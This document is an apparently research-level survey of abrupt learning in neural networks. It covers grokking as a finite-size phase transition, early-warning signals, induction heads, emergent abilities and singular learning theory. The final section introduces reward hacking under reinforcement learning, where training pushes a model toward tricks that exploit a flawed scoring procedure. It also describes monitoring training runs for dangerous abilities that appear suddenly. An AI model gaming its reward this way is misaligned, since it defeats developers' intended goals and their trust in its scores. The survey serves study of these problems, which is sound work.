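A deep network without a loop can respond very steeply to a change in its weights, but this is not a bifurcation, because the network has a fixed number of layers and a bifurcation's sharp threshold exists only in the long run. For example, the rule $x \to (1+\mu)x - x^3$ has a pitchfork bifurcation at $\mu = 0$, but after any fixed number of repetitions the result varies smoothly with $\mu$. At $\mu = 0.1$, the rule has a stable state at 0.32, but ten repetitions starting from 0.01 reach only 0.026.

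Dinc and colleagues leave open whether anything like a ghost explains sudden learning in transformers. A transformer has direct access to earlier parts of its input, so it doesn't need slow activity to retain them. Dinc and colleagues suggest that its critical learning rate may therefore fall less steeply as the delay grows, which researchers could test.

Some language models contain internal loops, in addition to the loop created when each new word they generate becomes part of the next input. Farid explains that state-space models update a hidden state by a linear rule, and that their designers choose the rule's eigenvalues to control memory and stability. A linear rule cannot have two separate stable states, so a linear layer cannot by itself acquire a memory through a pitchfork or saddle-node bifurcation. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*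 (2026) gives an example in which a linear model failed to represent a simulated decision process with two such states, while a nonlinear model succeeded.

Looped transformers are a better candidate because they apply the same block of layers repeatedly. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), each layer in the loop often settles into its own fixed point, a state that further repetitions don't change. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) finds that in one such model, Huginn, tokens (the pieces of text it processes) settle after different numbers of repetitions. *Solve the Loop* (2026) replaces the set number of repetitions with a search for the fixed point.

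These models have the long-run states that a bifurcation requires, so the method of Essex and colleagues should work on them too. Researchers could save the weights at intervals during training, freeze each set and repeat the loop until the activity settles. A jump in the model's ability that coincided with a fixed point appearing, disappearing or losing its stability would be direct evidence of a bifurcation inside a language model.

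## Grokking: testing a late jump in accuracy as a phase transition

Ordinary transformers, which have no internal loop, also make sudden jumps in ability during training. The best-studied example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalizes to new examples only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in small networks learning modular arithmetic.

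Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 gives 13, and there are 97² = 9,409 possible questions. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer on a fifth of these questions. It answered every training question correctly after about 500 steps, but its accuracy on the other questions stayed near chance for thousands of steps. That accuracy jumped to 99% at step 14,360 on average, across ten sets of starting weights.

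The optimization pressure comes largely from weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Once a network has memorized its examples, the training loss has little effect on the weights, but weight decay keeps pushing them toward zero. The usual explanation is that a general rule needs smaller weights than memorized answers do, so weight decay favors the rule. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, found that tasks which grokked with weight decay did not grok without it. Xu compared separate runs, so we don't know whether a network that has already grokked needs weight decay to stay that way.

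Because training time is not a control parameter, researchers looking for a threshold have to vary another quantity, such as the fraction of all possible questions that the network trains on.

### Large systems and long times

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, a term from the physics of systems with many parts. A magnet, for example, consists of tiny units that tend to align with each other while heat keeps flipping them. In a magnet of any finite size, long-run averages change smoothly with temperature. In the strict sense, a phase transition is a jump or kink in these averages, which appears only in the limit of infinitely many units.

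A bifurcation is a change in a system's long-run behavior, and the system doesn't have to be large. Even a recurrent network with a single unit, $dx/dt = -x + \tanh(wx)$, has one at $w = 1$.

A phase transition and a bifurcation coincide in a very large magnet whose units all influence each other equally. The magnet's average alignment follows exactly the same equation as the single unit, with $w$ equal to the strength of the influence divided by the temperature, so the phase transition is a pitchfork bifurcation of this average. In a smaller magnet, random flips occasionally switch the whole magnet from one aligned state to the other, which makes the threshold less sharp.

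A phase transition can be continuous, meaning the order parameter grows from zero, or discontinuous, meaning it jumps and two states coexist near the threshold. These types correspond roughly to soft and hard onset.

A single steep curve doesn't prove that there is a phase transition or a bifurcation. Suppose accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as the training fraction goes from 0.38 to 0.42. The rise may be smooth and stay 0.04 wide at every system size, or it may be a real jump blurred by the system's finite size. Repeating the experiment with larger systems can tell these apart, because the width of a blurred jump shrinks toward zero as the system grows. Physicists call this method finite-size scaling.

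### Growing the clock

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied the method to modular addition. They measured system size by $p$, the number of hours on the clock, rather than by the number of weights, because widening the network changes the kind of system, while enlarging the clock keeps the network and the kind of task the same. They used only prime values of $p$, so that no clock contains a smaller one.

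The control parameter is the training fraction, $f$. A broad sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. A finer sweep covered six primes from 149 to 397, two of which were not in the broad sweep, and eleven fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. Each combination of prime and fraction was run with 50 sets of starting weights, for a total of 9,800 runs on addition.

The order parameter describes the network's internal representation, a list of 128 numbers that it computes for each question just before answering. Bi and colleagues found the directions in which these lists vary most from question to question, and compared the top five with the rest:

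$$m = \ln\left(\frac{\text{variance in the top five directions}}{\text{variance in all other directions}}\right)$$

$m$ is 0 if the top five account for half of the variance and 4.6 if they account for 99%. A network that has learned the rule concentrates its representation in a few directions. Bi and colleagues measured $m$ on questions outside the training set and averaged it over the last part of each run.

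As $p$ grew, the rise of $m$ with $f$ became steeper and settled near one fraction. To locate the threshold, they calculated for each $p$ and $f$

$$U = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4\rangle}{3\,\langle m^2\rangle^2}$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the 50 runs. This quantity, modeled on the Binder cumulant of statistical physics, depends only on how the runs differ relative to their typical size. If all runs agree, $U$ is 2/3. At a true transition, the spread of outcomes has the same shape for every system size, so the curves of $U$ against $f$ should all cross at the same point.

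The crossings clustered around $f = 0.390$ in the broad sweep, with a spread of 0.057, and around 0.418 in the finer one, with a spread of 0.019. Neither sweep showed a significant drift with $p$. The two values differ by more than the finer sweep's spread, but the broad sweep included no fractions between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50, so it located the crossing only roughly. Bi and colleagues also had to select a main group of crossings and set the others aside.

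Next they tested whether the change was a smooth crossover, which stays gradual however large the system becomes. For each $p$, they measured the variance of $m$ between runs and took its peak. This peak should keep growing with system size at a true transition but level off in a smooth crossover. They fitted the peaks with a power law, which keeps growing, and with $1 - e^{-bp}$, which levels off. They then compared the two fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that weighs a model's error against its number of adjustable parameters.

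The power law fit better by 11.4 in the broad sweep and by 16.8 in the finer one. Both curves have two adjustable parameters, so these margins depend only on the errors. If each prime counts as one data point, the leveling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times the power law's in the broad sweep and about 16 times in the finer one.

This is strong evidence against that particular leveling curve but, as Bi and colleagues acknowledge, weaker evidence against smooth crossovers in general. The leveling curve bends downward from the start, so a peak that grew quickly up to $p = 397$ and leveled off later would also fit the power law better. In addition, $m$ has no upper limit. If the networks that learn the rule reach higher values of $m$ on larger clocks, the variance between runs can grow even if the boundary stays just as blurred.

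### Continuous or discontinuous?

In the broad sweep, the lowest value of $U$ tended toward zero as $p$ grew, which suggested a continuous transition. In the finer sweep, it was negative for the two largest primes and extrapolated to $-0.67 \pm 0.11$ at infinite size. A negative value arises when a minority of runs have a much larger $m$ than the rest, as they might near a discontinuous jump.

But a discontinuous transition should also produce two separate groups of runs, one in each coexisting state. Bi and colleagues found only a single cluster at every point they examined, so they leave the type of transition unresolved. One of their two checks may have been too strict, because it required the groups to be of similar size. If a fifth of the runs had the same large $m$ and the rest had $m = 0$, $U$ would be $-0.67$, but the groups might be too unequal to pass the check. A few outlying runs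 could also make $U$ negative without any second state.

To test directly for hysteresis, one could let a network grok at $f = 0.5$, gradually remove training questions, and check whether it still generalizes below $f = 0.39$. Bi and colleagues instead started every run from fresh random weights and kept $f$ fixed.

The threshold may also depend on how long the networks train. Every run that had not grokked by 40,000 steps ended there, whatever the value of $p$. At $f = 0.4$, that is about 18,000 passes through the training questions for $p = 53$ but only 325 for $p = 397$. So a run below the supposed threshold may have needed more time to grok.

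There is some reason to suspect that the threshold depends on the length of the runs. In the main experiment by Truong and colleagues, all ten networks grokked at $f = 0.20$, half the supposed critical fraction, with the same strength of weight decay. Those networks had one layer instead of two, and their learning rate was twice as high. Xu found that halving the learning rate roughly doubles the time to grok, so slow runs at a low fraction could easily fail to grok within 40,000 steps. Longer runs would show whether the threshold stays where it is.

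No one calculated the critical fraction in advance, and it is not a universal constant. Rough estimates from the broad sweep were 0.411 for addition, 0.431 for multiplication and 0.465 for subtraction. For $p = 113$, the boundary also moved with the strength of weight decay.

### Rival accounts

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2024) argue that the transition is discontinuous. Their theory concerns two-layer networks in a mean-field limit, in which each unit responds only to the average behavior of the others. The negative values of $U$ are consistent with a discontinuous transition, but the absence of a second group of runs is not.

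Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) compare grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. A liquid that cools too quickly is trapped in a disordered arrangement and moves only slowly toward a better one, without crossing any threshold. Bi and colleagues reply that shared crossings and a growing peak fit a transition better than a general slowdown. The fixed training time weakens this reply, because if relaxation were slower at low $f$, there would also be a boundary between runs that finish in time and runs that don't.

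An older account holds that progress is gradual but hidden. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) took apart a small transformer that had learned modular addition and worked out its method. The network represents each number $a$ as an angle, $2\pi k a/p$, for a few whole numbers $k$. It combines the sines and cosines of two such angles to get the cosine and sine of their sum, for example by

$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

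Each candidate answer $c$ then gets a score that depends on $\cos\left(2\pi k(a + b - c)/p\right)$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorization, formation of this circuit, and a cleanup in which the memorized answers disappear. They also introduced progress measures, which track the circuit's growth while accuracy on new questions is still poor.

Truong and colleagues found a similar pattern in five runs. The match between the network's representation and these waves, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.12 at the start to 0.25 after about 200 steps, and was 0.62 when the network grokked about 14,000 steps later. Accuracy can jump during such steady growth because it depends only on which answer has the highest score. When the circuit's contribution exceeds the errors left over from memorization, many answers become correct at nearly the same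 time.

Hidden progress does not rule out a phase transition. It happens over time within one run, while Bi and colleagues compare the end points of runs trained on different fractions of the data. A network could approach its final state gradually even if the type of final state changed sharply at some fraction.

According to Truong and colleagues, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) produced grokking without a neural network or gradient descent. Explanations that depend on how networks train therefore can't account for every case of grokking. These include Ersoy and Wiesner's proposal that noise drives a network out of a metastable state.

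### Do a few directions dominate?

Xu tracked the weights of small transformers during training on six arithmetic tasks and saw grokking on four of them. A transformer uses its attention weights to combine information from different positions. A single direction accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance in the path of these weights, which looks like the behavior of a system with one dominant mode.

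An experiment by Xu is evidence against that reading. Xu allowed the weights to move only along 16 leading directions of their earlier path, and none of 12 runs grokked. Removing three quarters of the movement in all other directions delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps. Grokking therefore needs the small part of the movement outside the leading directions, which an equation for those directions alone would leave out.

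(As a control, Xu used 16 random directions, and partial removal then made almost no difference. It could hardly have made one. Sixteen random directions out of 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient, so the procedure shrank the whole gradient evenly, and the optimizer's own rescaling would largely undo that.)

### Warning signals in theory

Hennick and Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, base a warning signal on critical slowing down. They record the loss on each probe example over a sliding window of training steps, then calculate how strongly these losses rise and fall together. When a network starts to learn something that affects many examples, one shared pattern of fluctuation grows larger than the others. They prove that this measure gives early warning of continuous transitions.

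An accompanying post, *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, explains why discontinuous transitions are harder to anticipate. Near a continuous transition, the valley holding the system flattens, so disturbances fade more slowly and fluctuations grow. At a discontinuous transition, the system may jump to another valley while its current one is still steep, so these signs may not appear first.

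That is right for jumps caused by noise. But gradient descent with little noise stays in its valley until the valley disappears, and the valley flattens just before a saddle-node bifurcation. This is why critical slowing down gave warning of a hard onset in the deep linear networks. Noise therefore causes the lack of warning, and a discontinuous transition can still show warning signs if noise is weak.

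The post reports that the signal worked without tuning on essentially every case, including grokking. Almost all of these were known transitions whose timing the researchers could check, and the post gives no lead times or false alarm rates. A reader also objected in a comment that a skill learned gradually would make the losses on related examples move together too, so the signal may detect any kind of learning.

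### Warning signals in practice

Three other signals precede the jump in accuracy, but none measures how quickly a network recovers from a disturbance, so they do not test critical slowing down directly.

Truong and colleagues use the entropy of the representation. If $p_k$ is now the share of the variance in direction $k$, out of $d$ directions, the normalized entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln d}\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

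$H$ is 1 if the representation varies equally in all directions and 0 if it varies in only one. The alarm goes off when $H$ falls by more than 0.05 within five consecutive measurements, taken 200 steps apart.

They also propose a critical value, $H = 0.609$, which is the average of $H$ at the moment of grokking in the same ten runs, where it ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. A threshold set this way can't give advance warning in every run. In three of their five additional runs, $H$ was still above 0.609 when the network grokked.

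Their formula for the time left before grokking explains about half of the variance in that time, with a 95% range of roughly 6,000 steps in either direction. The much smaller error they highlight, 4.1%, is for forecasts made one step before grokking.

Wang (2026), in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, treats the gradient like stress in an earthquake model. Large gradient values pass part of their load to neighbors in an artificial network, which can set off an avalanche. The signal is an exponent, $D$, that describes how the largest avalanche grows with network size. On modular addition, $D$ fell from above 1 to below 1 at grokking.

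Wang could see this crossing only after aligning the runs by their known grokking times. About 100 to 200 epochs before the jump, runs that grokked already differed from runs that never did, but Wang sorted them by outcome before comparing them. Calculating $D$ also requires networks of several sizes, so no one could use it to monitor a single run.

In Wang (2026), *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, $D$ rose through 1 instead of falling when the task was the logical function XOR. XOR has only four examples and no separate test set, so its sudden learning is not delayed generalization.

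Xu's signal is a measure of curvature. Take two small batches of training examples, A and B. On a loss with no curvature, a gradient step on A followed by one on B leads to the same weights as the reverse order. Otherwise, for a small learning rate $\eta$, the two end points differ by about

$$\eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

where $g$ is a batch's gradient and $H$ with a subscript is its matrix of second derivatives. Xu divides the length of this difference by the lengths of both steps. The alarm goes off when the result exceeds 20 and is also more than ten times its early value.

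In the study of modular arithmetic, the signal appeared before grokking in all 12 runs at the main learning rate. But it also rose to 30 to 50 times its early value on the two tasks that never grokked, well past the rule's tenfold threshold. On tasks that did grok, it rose at least 513-fold, so its final size separates the two groups perfectly. Xu notes that this separation is apparent only in retrospect, because the curves overlap early in training. The false alarms may occur because the measure has one gradient in its numerator and two in its denominator, so it can rise when gradients shrink even if the curvature stays the same.

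In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) then applied the same rule to two new tasks, translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions (SCAN) and tracking the depth of nested parentheses. Because the rule was already fixed, this is the fairest test of a warning signal for grokking so far.

| Signal and task | Rule fixed before the study? | Grokked runs with a warning | Lead time |
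|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, modular arithmetic | no | 12 of 12 | 600 to 1,600 steps |
| Curvature, SCAN | yes | 11 of 12 | 800 to 112,000 steps |
| Curvature, parentheses | yes | 14 or 15 of 15 | 200 to 65,000 steps |
| Entropy, modular addition | no | 10 of 10 | 1,020 steps on average |
| Entropy, combining permutations | no | 5 of 10 | no average given |
| Avalanche exponent, modular addition | no | compares groups only | 100 to 200 epochs |

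On SCAN, Xu detected the onset of the curvature signal in 11 runs, and it preceded grokking in all of them. The signal missed one other run that grokked. For parentheses, Xu gives the number of successful warnings as 14 in some places and 15 in others. Misses were more common in the earlier study's sweep of learning rates, where up to 72 runs grokked but the analysis of lead times includes only the 43 with a detectable onset.

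False alarms are harder to count. Xu reports no false positives among six control runs on the two new tasks, but this means only that none of the controls grokked, and the signal may still have risen in them. The entropy signal clearly failed in a simpler network without attention, where entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15 but accuracy on new questions stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps.

Lead times also depend on the definition of grokking. In one run on parentheses, the warning came 2,700 steps early if grokking means at least 98% accuracy on three consecutive checks, but only 400 steps early if it means reaching 95% once.

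Xu fits the SCAN lead times with a power law, $0.149\,t^{1.18}$, where $t$ is the step at which the network groks. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before training began. The fit looks good mainly because the signal always appears early, between steps 700 and 3,000, so the lead is nearly the same as the grokking time. The timing of the warning is therefore a poor predictor of when grokking will happen. Of two runs at the same learning rate, one gave the warning at step 1,000 and grokked at step 1,800, while the other gave it at step 1,500 and grokked at step 16,000.

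## Abilities that appear during pretraining or with model size

Most experiments on grokking train small networks repeatedly on the same few thousand questions. Large language models also seem to gain abilities suddenly. Some researchers follow a single model through pretraining and find a short stretch in which it learns something new. Others compare finished models of different sizes and find that an ability is missing up to some size and present above it. Only the first approach describes a change in one system.

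### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change within a training run is the formation of induction heads. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information from one position in a text to another. An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" occurred earlier and the text has just reached "Ada" again, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely to be predicted next. This takes two heads in different layers. The first records, at each token, which token came before it. The second uses these records to find the token that followed the earlier "Ada" and copy it.

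*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 34 transformers over the course of training. Early in training, models with at least two layers went through a short "phase change", visible as a bump in the loss curve. Induction heads formed in this period, and the models gained most of their ability to use earlier text, measured by how much better they predict the 500th token than the 50th. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the gain shifted to match. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced their ability to use earlier text. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational.

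A circuit like this can form suddenly without a bifurcation, because each of its two parts is of little use without the other. The two-layer linear network is the simplest example. Without weight decay, a feature of strength 1 grows as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2x(1 - x)$$

If $x$ starts at one millionth, it takes 5.8 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. The unlearned state, $x = 0$, was unstable from the start, and the network just took a long time to leave it. Networks with many features can move through a series of such plateaus, which researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), nobody has fully established the connection between these dynamics and the specialization of attention heads in realistic transformers.

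There is direct evidence that models are held back by having to learn where to look. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models with saved snapshots from training. The models had from 14 to 410 million weights, and each size was trained with ten random seeds. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights.) On a task that required repeating an earlier pattern, the probability of the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one snapshot and the next. Imposing the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later snapshot on the earlier one was enough to recover most of the missing performance. In a separate artificial task, the researchers pushed the heads toward the correct pattern from the start, and the network learned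 smoothly and almost at once.

### When induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a formula for the number of training steps before induction heads appear:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of text sequences in a batch and $C$ is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, the formula predicts onset after about 2,800 steps for a batch of 16 and about 780 for a batch of 512. Predicted and observed onsets, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. Researchers can therefore estimate the onset before a run begins, which is rare for sudden changes in training. But the constants come from fitting measured runs, and the formula predicts a time rather than a critical value.

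Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on this onset in models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, but Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learn the repetition task earlier on average. The two results may be compatible. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the best head began to attend to the right position, while Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the right token became the model's top prediction. A small model could well reach the first point long before the second. Baherwani and colleagues also included much smaller models.

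The training text itself supplies better control parameters. Call $P_A$ the share of positions at which a token recurs, so that there is an earlier pattern to copy, and $P_B$ the probability that the same token follows it again. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text with different values of the two. The heads reached half of their full strength along the curve

$$P_B = 0.156\, P_A^{-0.378}$$

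If 10% of positions have a pattern to copy, the pattern has to hold about 37% of the time. If only 1% do, it has to hold about 89% of the time.

One can vary both quantities smoothly and hold them fixed. But the boundary is not very sharp, since at $P_A = 0.1$ the fitted strength rises from 0.03 at $P_B = 0.2$ to 0.83 at $P_B = 0.5$. All the models trained on the same amount of text, and the boundary might move with longer training, as the critical fraction in grokking might. Each model was trained from scratch, so the experiment does not test whether a model that already has induction heads would lose them if the repetition disappeared from its training text.

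### Why size is a poor control parameter

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) made the second kind of sudden ability a prominent topic with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They catalogued 137 such abilities.

Bifurcation theory describes how one system changes as a parameter varies, but models of different sizes are separate systems, each trained from scratch. A state of a model with one billion weights has no counterpart in a model with two billion, so researchers can't follow a stable state from one size to the next to see whether it loses stability. They also can't gradually shrink the larger model to see whether an ability disappears at the size where it appeared. Larger models are often trained on more data too, so a new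 ability may not be due to size alone.

The finite-size tests of grokking varied the training fraction at each size, so size wasn't the control parameter there either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) also separates size from the control parameter. Zhao writes an ability as $A_s(\lambda)$, where $s$ is usually model scale and $\lambda$ is a condition of the task, and looks for cases in which the curve is smooth in $\lambda$ at every finite $s$ but approaches a jump as $s$ grows. A plot of accuracy against model size at one fixed $\lambda$ can't show how the shape of this curve changes with $s$.

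### A jump that comes from the score

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It completes the whole task with probability $p^{20}$, which is 0.12 at $p = 0.90$ and 0.82 at $p = 0.99$. Now suppose that the error per step falls with the square root of model size:

| Relative size | Error per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
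| 1 | 32% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 10% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.2% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 82% |

The error per step follows the same smooth law at every model size. But the smallest model would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many emergent abilities appear sudden because of how performance is scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that sharp jumps in all-or-nothing scores such as exact match became smooth curves under measures such as the probability of each token. Tests that mix easy and hard questions can also mislead. Zhao points out that if a model gets worse on the easy questions while it improves on the hard ones, its overall score can stay flat and then suddenly rise.

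The argument explains the rise in success without a threshold, but the rise is still real. For someone who needs all 20 steps done correctly, a model that succeeds 82% of the time is far more useful than one that succeeds 12% of the time. The argument can make the rise easier to forecast. If the error per step follows a known law, one can measure it in small models and calculate when the whole task will become feasible.

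### What remains under smooth measures

Some abilities still appear suddenly when they are scored with continuous metrics. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a reply by Du and colleagues, who plotted abilities against pretraining loss instead of model size. They found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a tipping point, and that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". Using loss is an improvement because it puts models of different sizes on a common scale. But loss is an outcome of training, so researchers can't set it directly and hold everything else fixed.

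Another reply is that most studies train only one model at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, even where the most common result jumped.

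In a made-up example, successful training runs score 90%, failed runs score 10%, and the chance of success rises from 0.4 at one model size to 0.6 at a larger one. The average score rises from 42% to 58%, but the most common score goes from 10% to 90%. Someone who trains one model at each size will often see a large jump in score.

Zhao and colleagues still found two groups when they replaced accuracy with the largest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously, so exact-match scoring did not produce the split. They also found two groups in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, after resetting the last attention layer and the output layer and training further on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 runs with the half-billion-weight model failed even to answer in the right format. At 10% the runs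 split into two groups, and above 20% all of them performed at about chance level or better. An experimenter could raise and lower the share of exam questions, unlike model size, while training a single model.

Two groups of outcomes could mean that training has two stable end states, as in the three-layer linear network, or that some runs had not yet learned the ability when training stopped. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same ability appears at different times in runs that differ only in their seed. If runs learn at random moments and the average wait is twice the length of training, 39% will have succeeded by the end. If the average wait is a third of the length of training, 95% will. The share of successes then changes smoothly with the average wait, and at any moment there are two groups, although every run would eventually succeed. Training the failed runs for longer would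 help distinguish the two explanations.

The addition experiment does show something like a threshold. The successful group appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied the width. Networks with a single layer failed to generalize however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues interpret the threshold as the minimum capacity for the task, though only larger networks succeeded on most seeds. This is a limit on what a network can learn, but researchers can't approach it gradually, as they could a bifurcation, because there is no depth between two layers and three.

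By 2026 the debate had partly moved from the shape of the curves to what happens inside the models. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell ask for a small set of internal variables that predict the behavior without reference to individual weights. This is close to asking whether a few modes dominate. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci adopt this standard in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), and conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They report that most of the 137 abilities have not been tested against the standard. Induction heads are among the few cases where researchers have identified a mechanism and changed the behavior by intervening on it.

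### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory defines "phase transition" exactly. It describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights instead of settling on one. After $n$ training examples, the probability of a set of weights is proportional to its initial probability times $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is its average loss.

The total probability of a region of weights depends on its lowest loss and on how many weights come close to it. The share of weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\varepsilon$ falls. For the loss $w^2$, the exponent $\lambda$ is 1/2, and for the flatter loss $w^4$ it is 1/4. This exponent, the local learning coefficient, serves as a measure of complexity, and a region with a low value has many weights that are nearly as good as the best.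 With $n$ examples, only weights within about $1/n$ of the minimum remain likely, so the share is about $n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of the region's probability, up to a term that is the same for all regions, is then

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n + c$$

where $L$ is now the lowest loss in the region and $c$ is roughly constant. The most probable region is the one with the lowest $F$, called the free energy. With few examples, a simple region can win despite a higher loss. As $n$ grows, $nL$ outgrows $\lambda \ln n$, and a more complex region with a lower loss takes over. This switch is the phase transition.

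Chen and others tested the formula in 2023 on a toy network that compresses six numbers into two and then restores them. Its good solutions arrange the inputs like the corners of a polygon. A pentagon, which has no corner for one of the inputs, has a loss of 0.0687 and a $\lambda$ of 7. A hexagon has a lower loss, 0.0482, but a $\lambda$ of 8.5, and its constant $c$ is higher by 2.75. The two free energies are equal when

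$$0.0206\,n = 1.5 \ln n + 2.75$$

which gives $n \approx 600$. When the researchers sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, the hexagon overtook the pentagon at about that number of examples.

This calculation successfully predicts the threshold, but the threshold is not a bifurcation, because both regions exist before and after the switch and only their probabilities change. In such a small system, even the probabilities change gradually. If we count only these two shapes, the formula gives the hexagon a probability of 10% with about 480 examples and 90% with about 720.

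The switch also need not happen quickly during training, because the Bayesian distribution covers all weights at once, while a network in training has one set of weights at a time and must move from the old region to the new one. It may stay in the old region long after the new one has become more probable, as the three-layer linear network did when the state of lowest loss changed. The height of the barrier between two regions can't be determined by comparing their free energies, so the comparison can't be used to predict how long the network will stay in the old region.

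*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) looked for a simple relation between the change in free energy and the time to a transition, modeled on the Arrhenius law. The evidence was mixed for both modular addition and the same kind of toy network. A method for estimating the barriers themselves is still future work.

Ordinary training of the toy network resembles the Bayesian account in one respect. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched known polygons, and whenever the network moved to another polygon, the loss fell and $\lambda$ rose. However, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the link between the Bayesian theory and stages in ordinary training as conjectural.

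### Watching a run for new abilities

Olsson and colleagues considered abrupt learning a safety problem because dangerous behavior could appear as abruptly as a useful skill. One response is to monitor training for signs of changes that the loss does not reveal.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report such a change in a transformer with 3.6 million weights that learned to write Shakespeare-style text letter by letter. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, several statistics of the generated text shifted together around epochs 230 to 250, while the loss curve stayed smooth. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. They treat the training epoch as the control variable, but it plays the role of time in the system.

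The change in their main order parameter also has a simpler explanation. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of this count by its mean. The ratio fell from about 1 to well below 1 for correct words and rose from well below 1 to about 1 for incorrect ones. If each word is correct with probability $q$, independently of the rest, the ratio is $1 - q$ for correct words and $q$ for incorrect ones, so any improvement in spelling, fast or slow, produces both changes. A word also counts as correct only if every letter is right, so the measure has the same weakness as $p^{20}$. These statistics are therefore weak evidence for a phase transition, though the model may well have improved quickly in those epochs.

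*Feature Lottery?* (2026) proposes a signal based on bifurcation theory, the ratio of a quantity $\beta$ to its critical value $\beta_c$. The test used an image network trained to match a slowly changing average of itself. Partway through training, the researchers switched some runs to very small batches. After 25 batches, the logarithm of the ratio was 6.98 in the altered run and 6.48 in the normal one, while the difference in loss was within the usual noise. The signal thus detected the switch early. But with natural logarithms, a value of 6.48 means that $\beta$ in the normal run was already about 650 times its critical value, so the signal was not a warning of an approaching threshold. The early difference also preceded an improvement, so an observer could not have used it to judge whether the change was good or bad.

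Hennick and Corlouer's signal, which tracks whether the losses on a set of probe examples rise and fall together, also responded to the formation of induction heads. It takes little enough compute to use during ordinary training. However, it misses any new ability that doesn't affect the losses on those examples. The researchers knew to look for induction heads, but anyone monitoring a large model for unknown abilities has to guess which ones might appear and include examples that depend on them.

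## Reward hacking under reinforcement learning

Developers already know to look for reward hacking, which arises in reinforcement learning (RL), where training directly optimizes for reward. If the scoring procedure gives more reward to a trick than to the intended solution, training pushes the model toward the trick.

### Sudden drops in simulated tasks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied when reward hacking begins. They used four simulations: steering cars through traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For these they wrote nine flawed rewards, called proxies, and paired each with a true reward that measured what a designer would want. They trained agents on the proxies, then scored them on both rewards.

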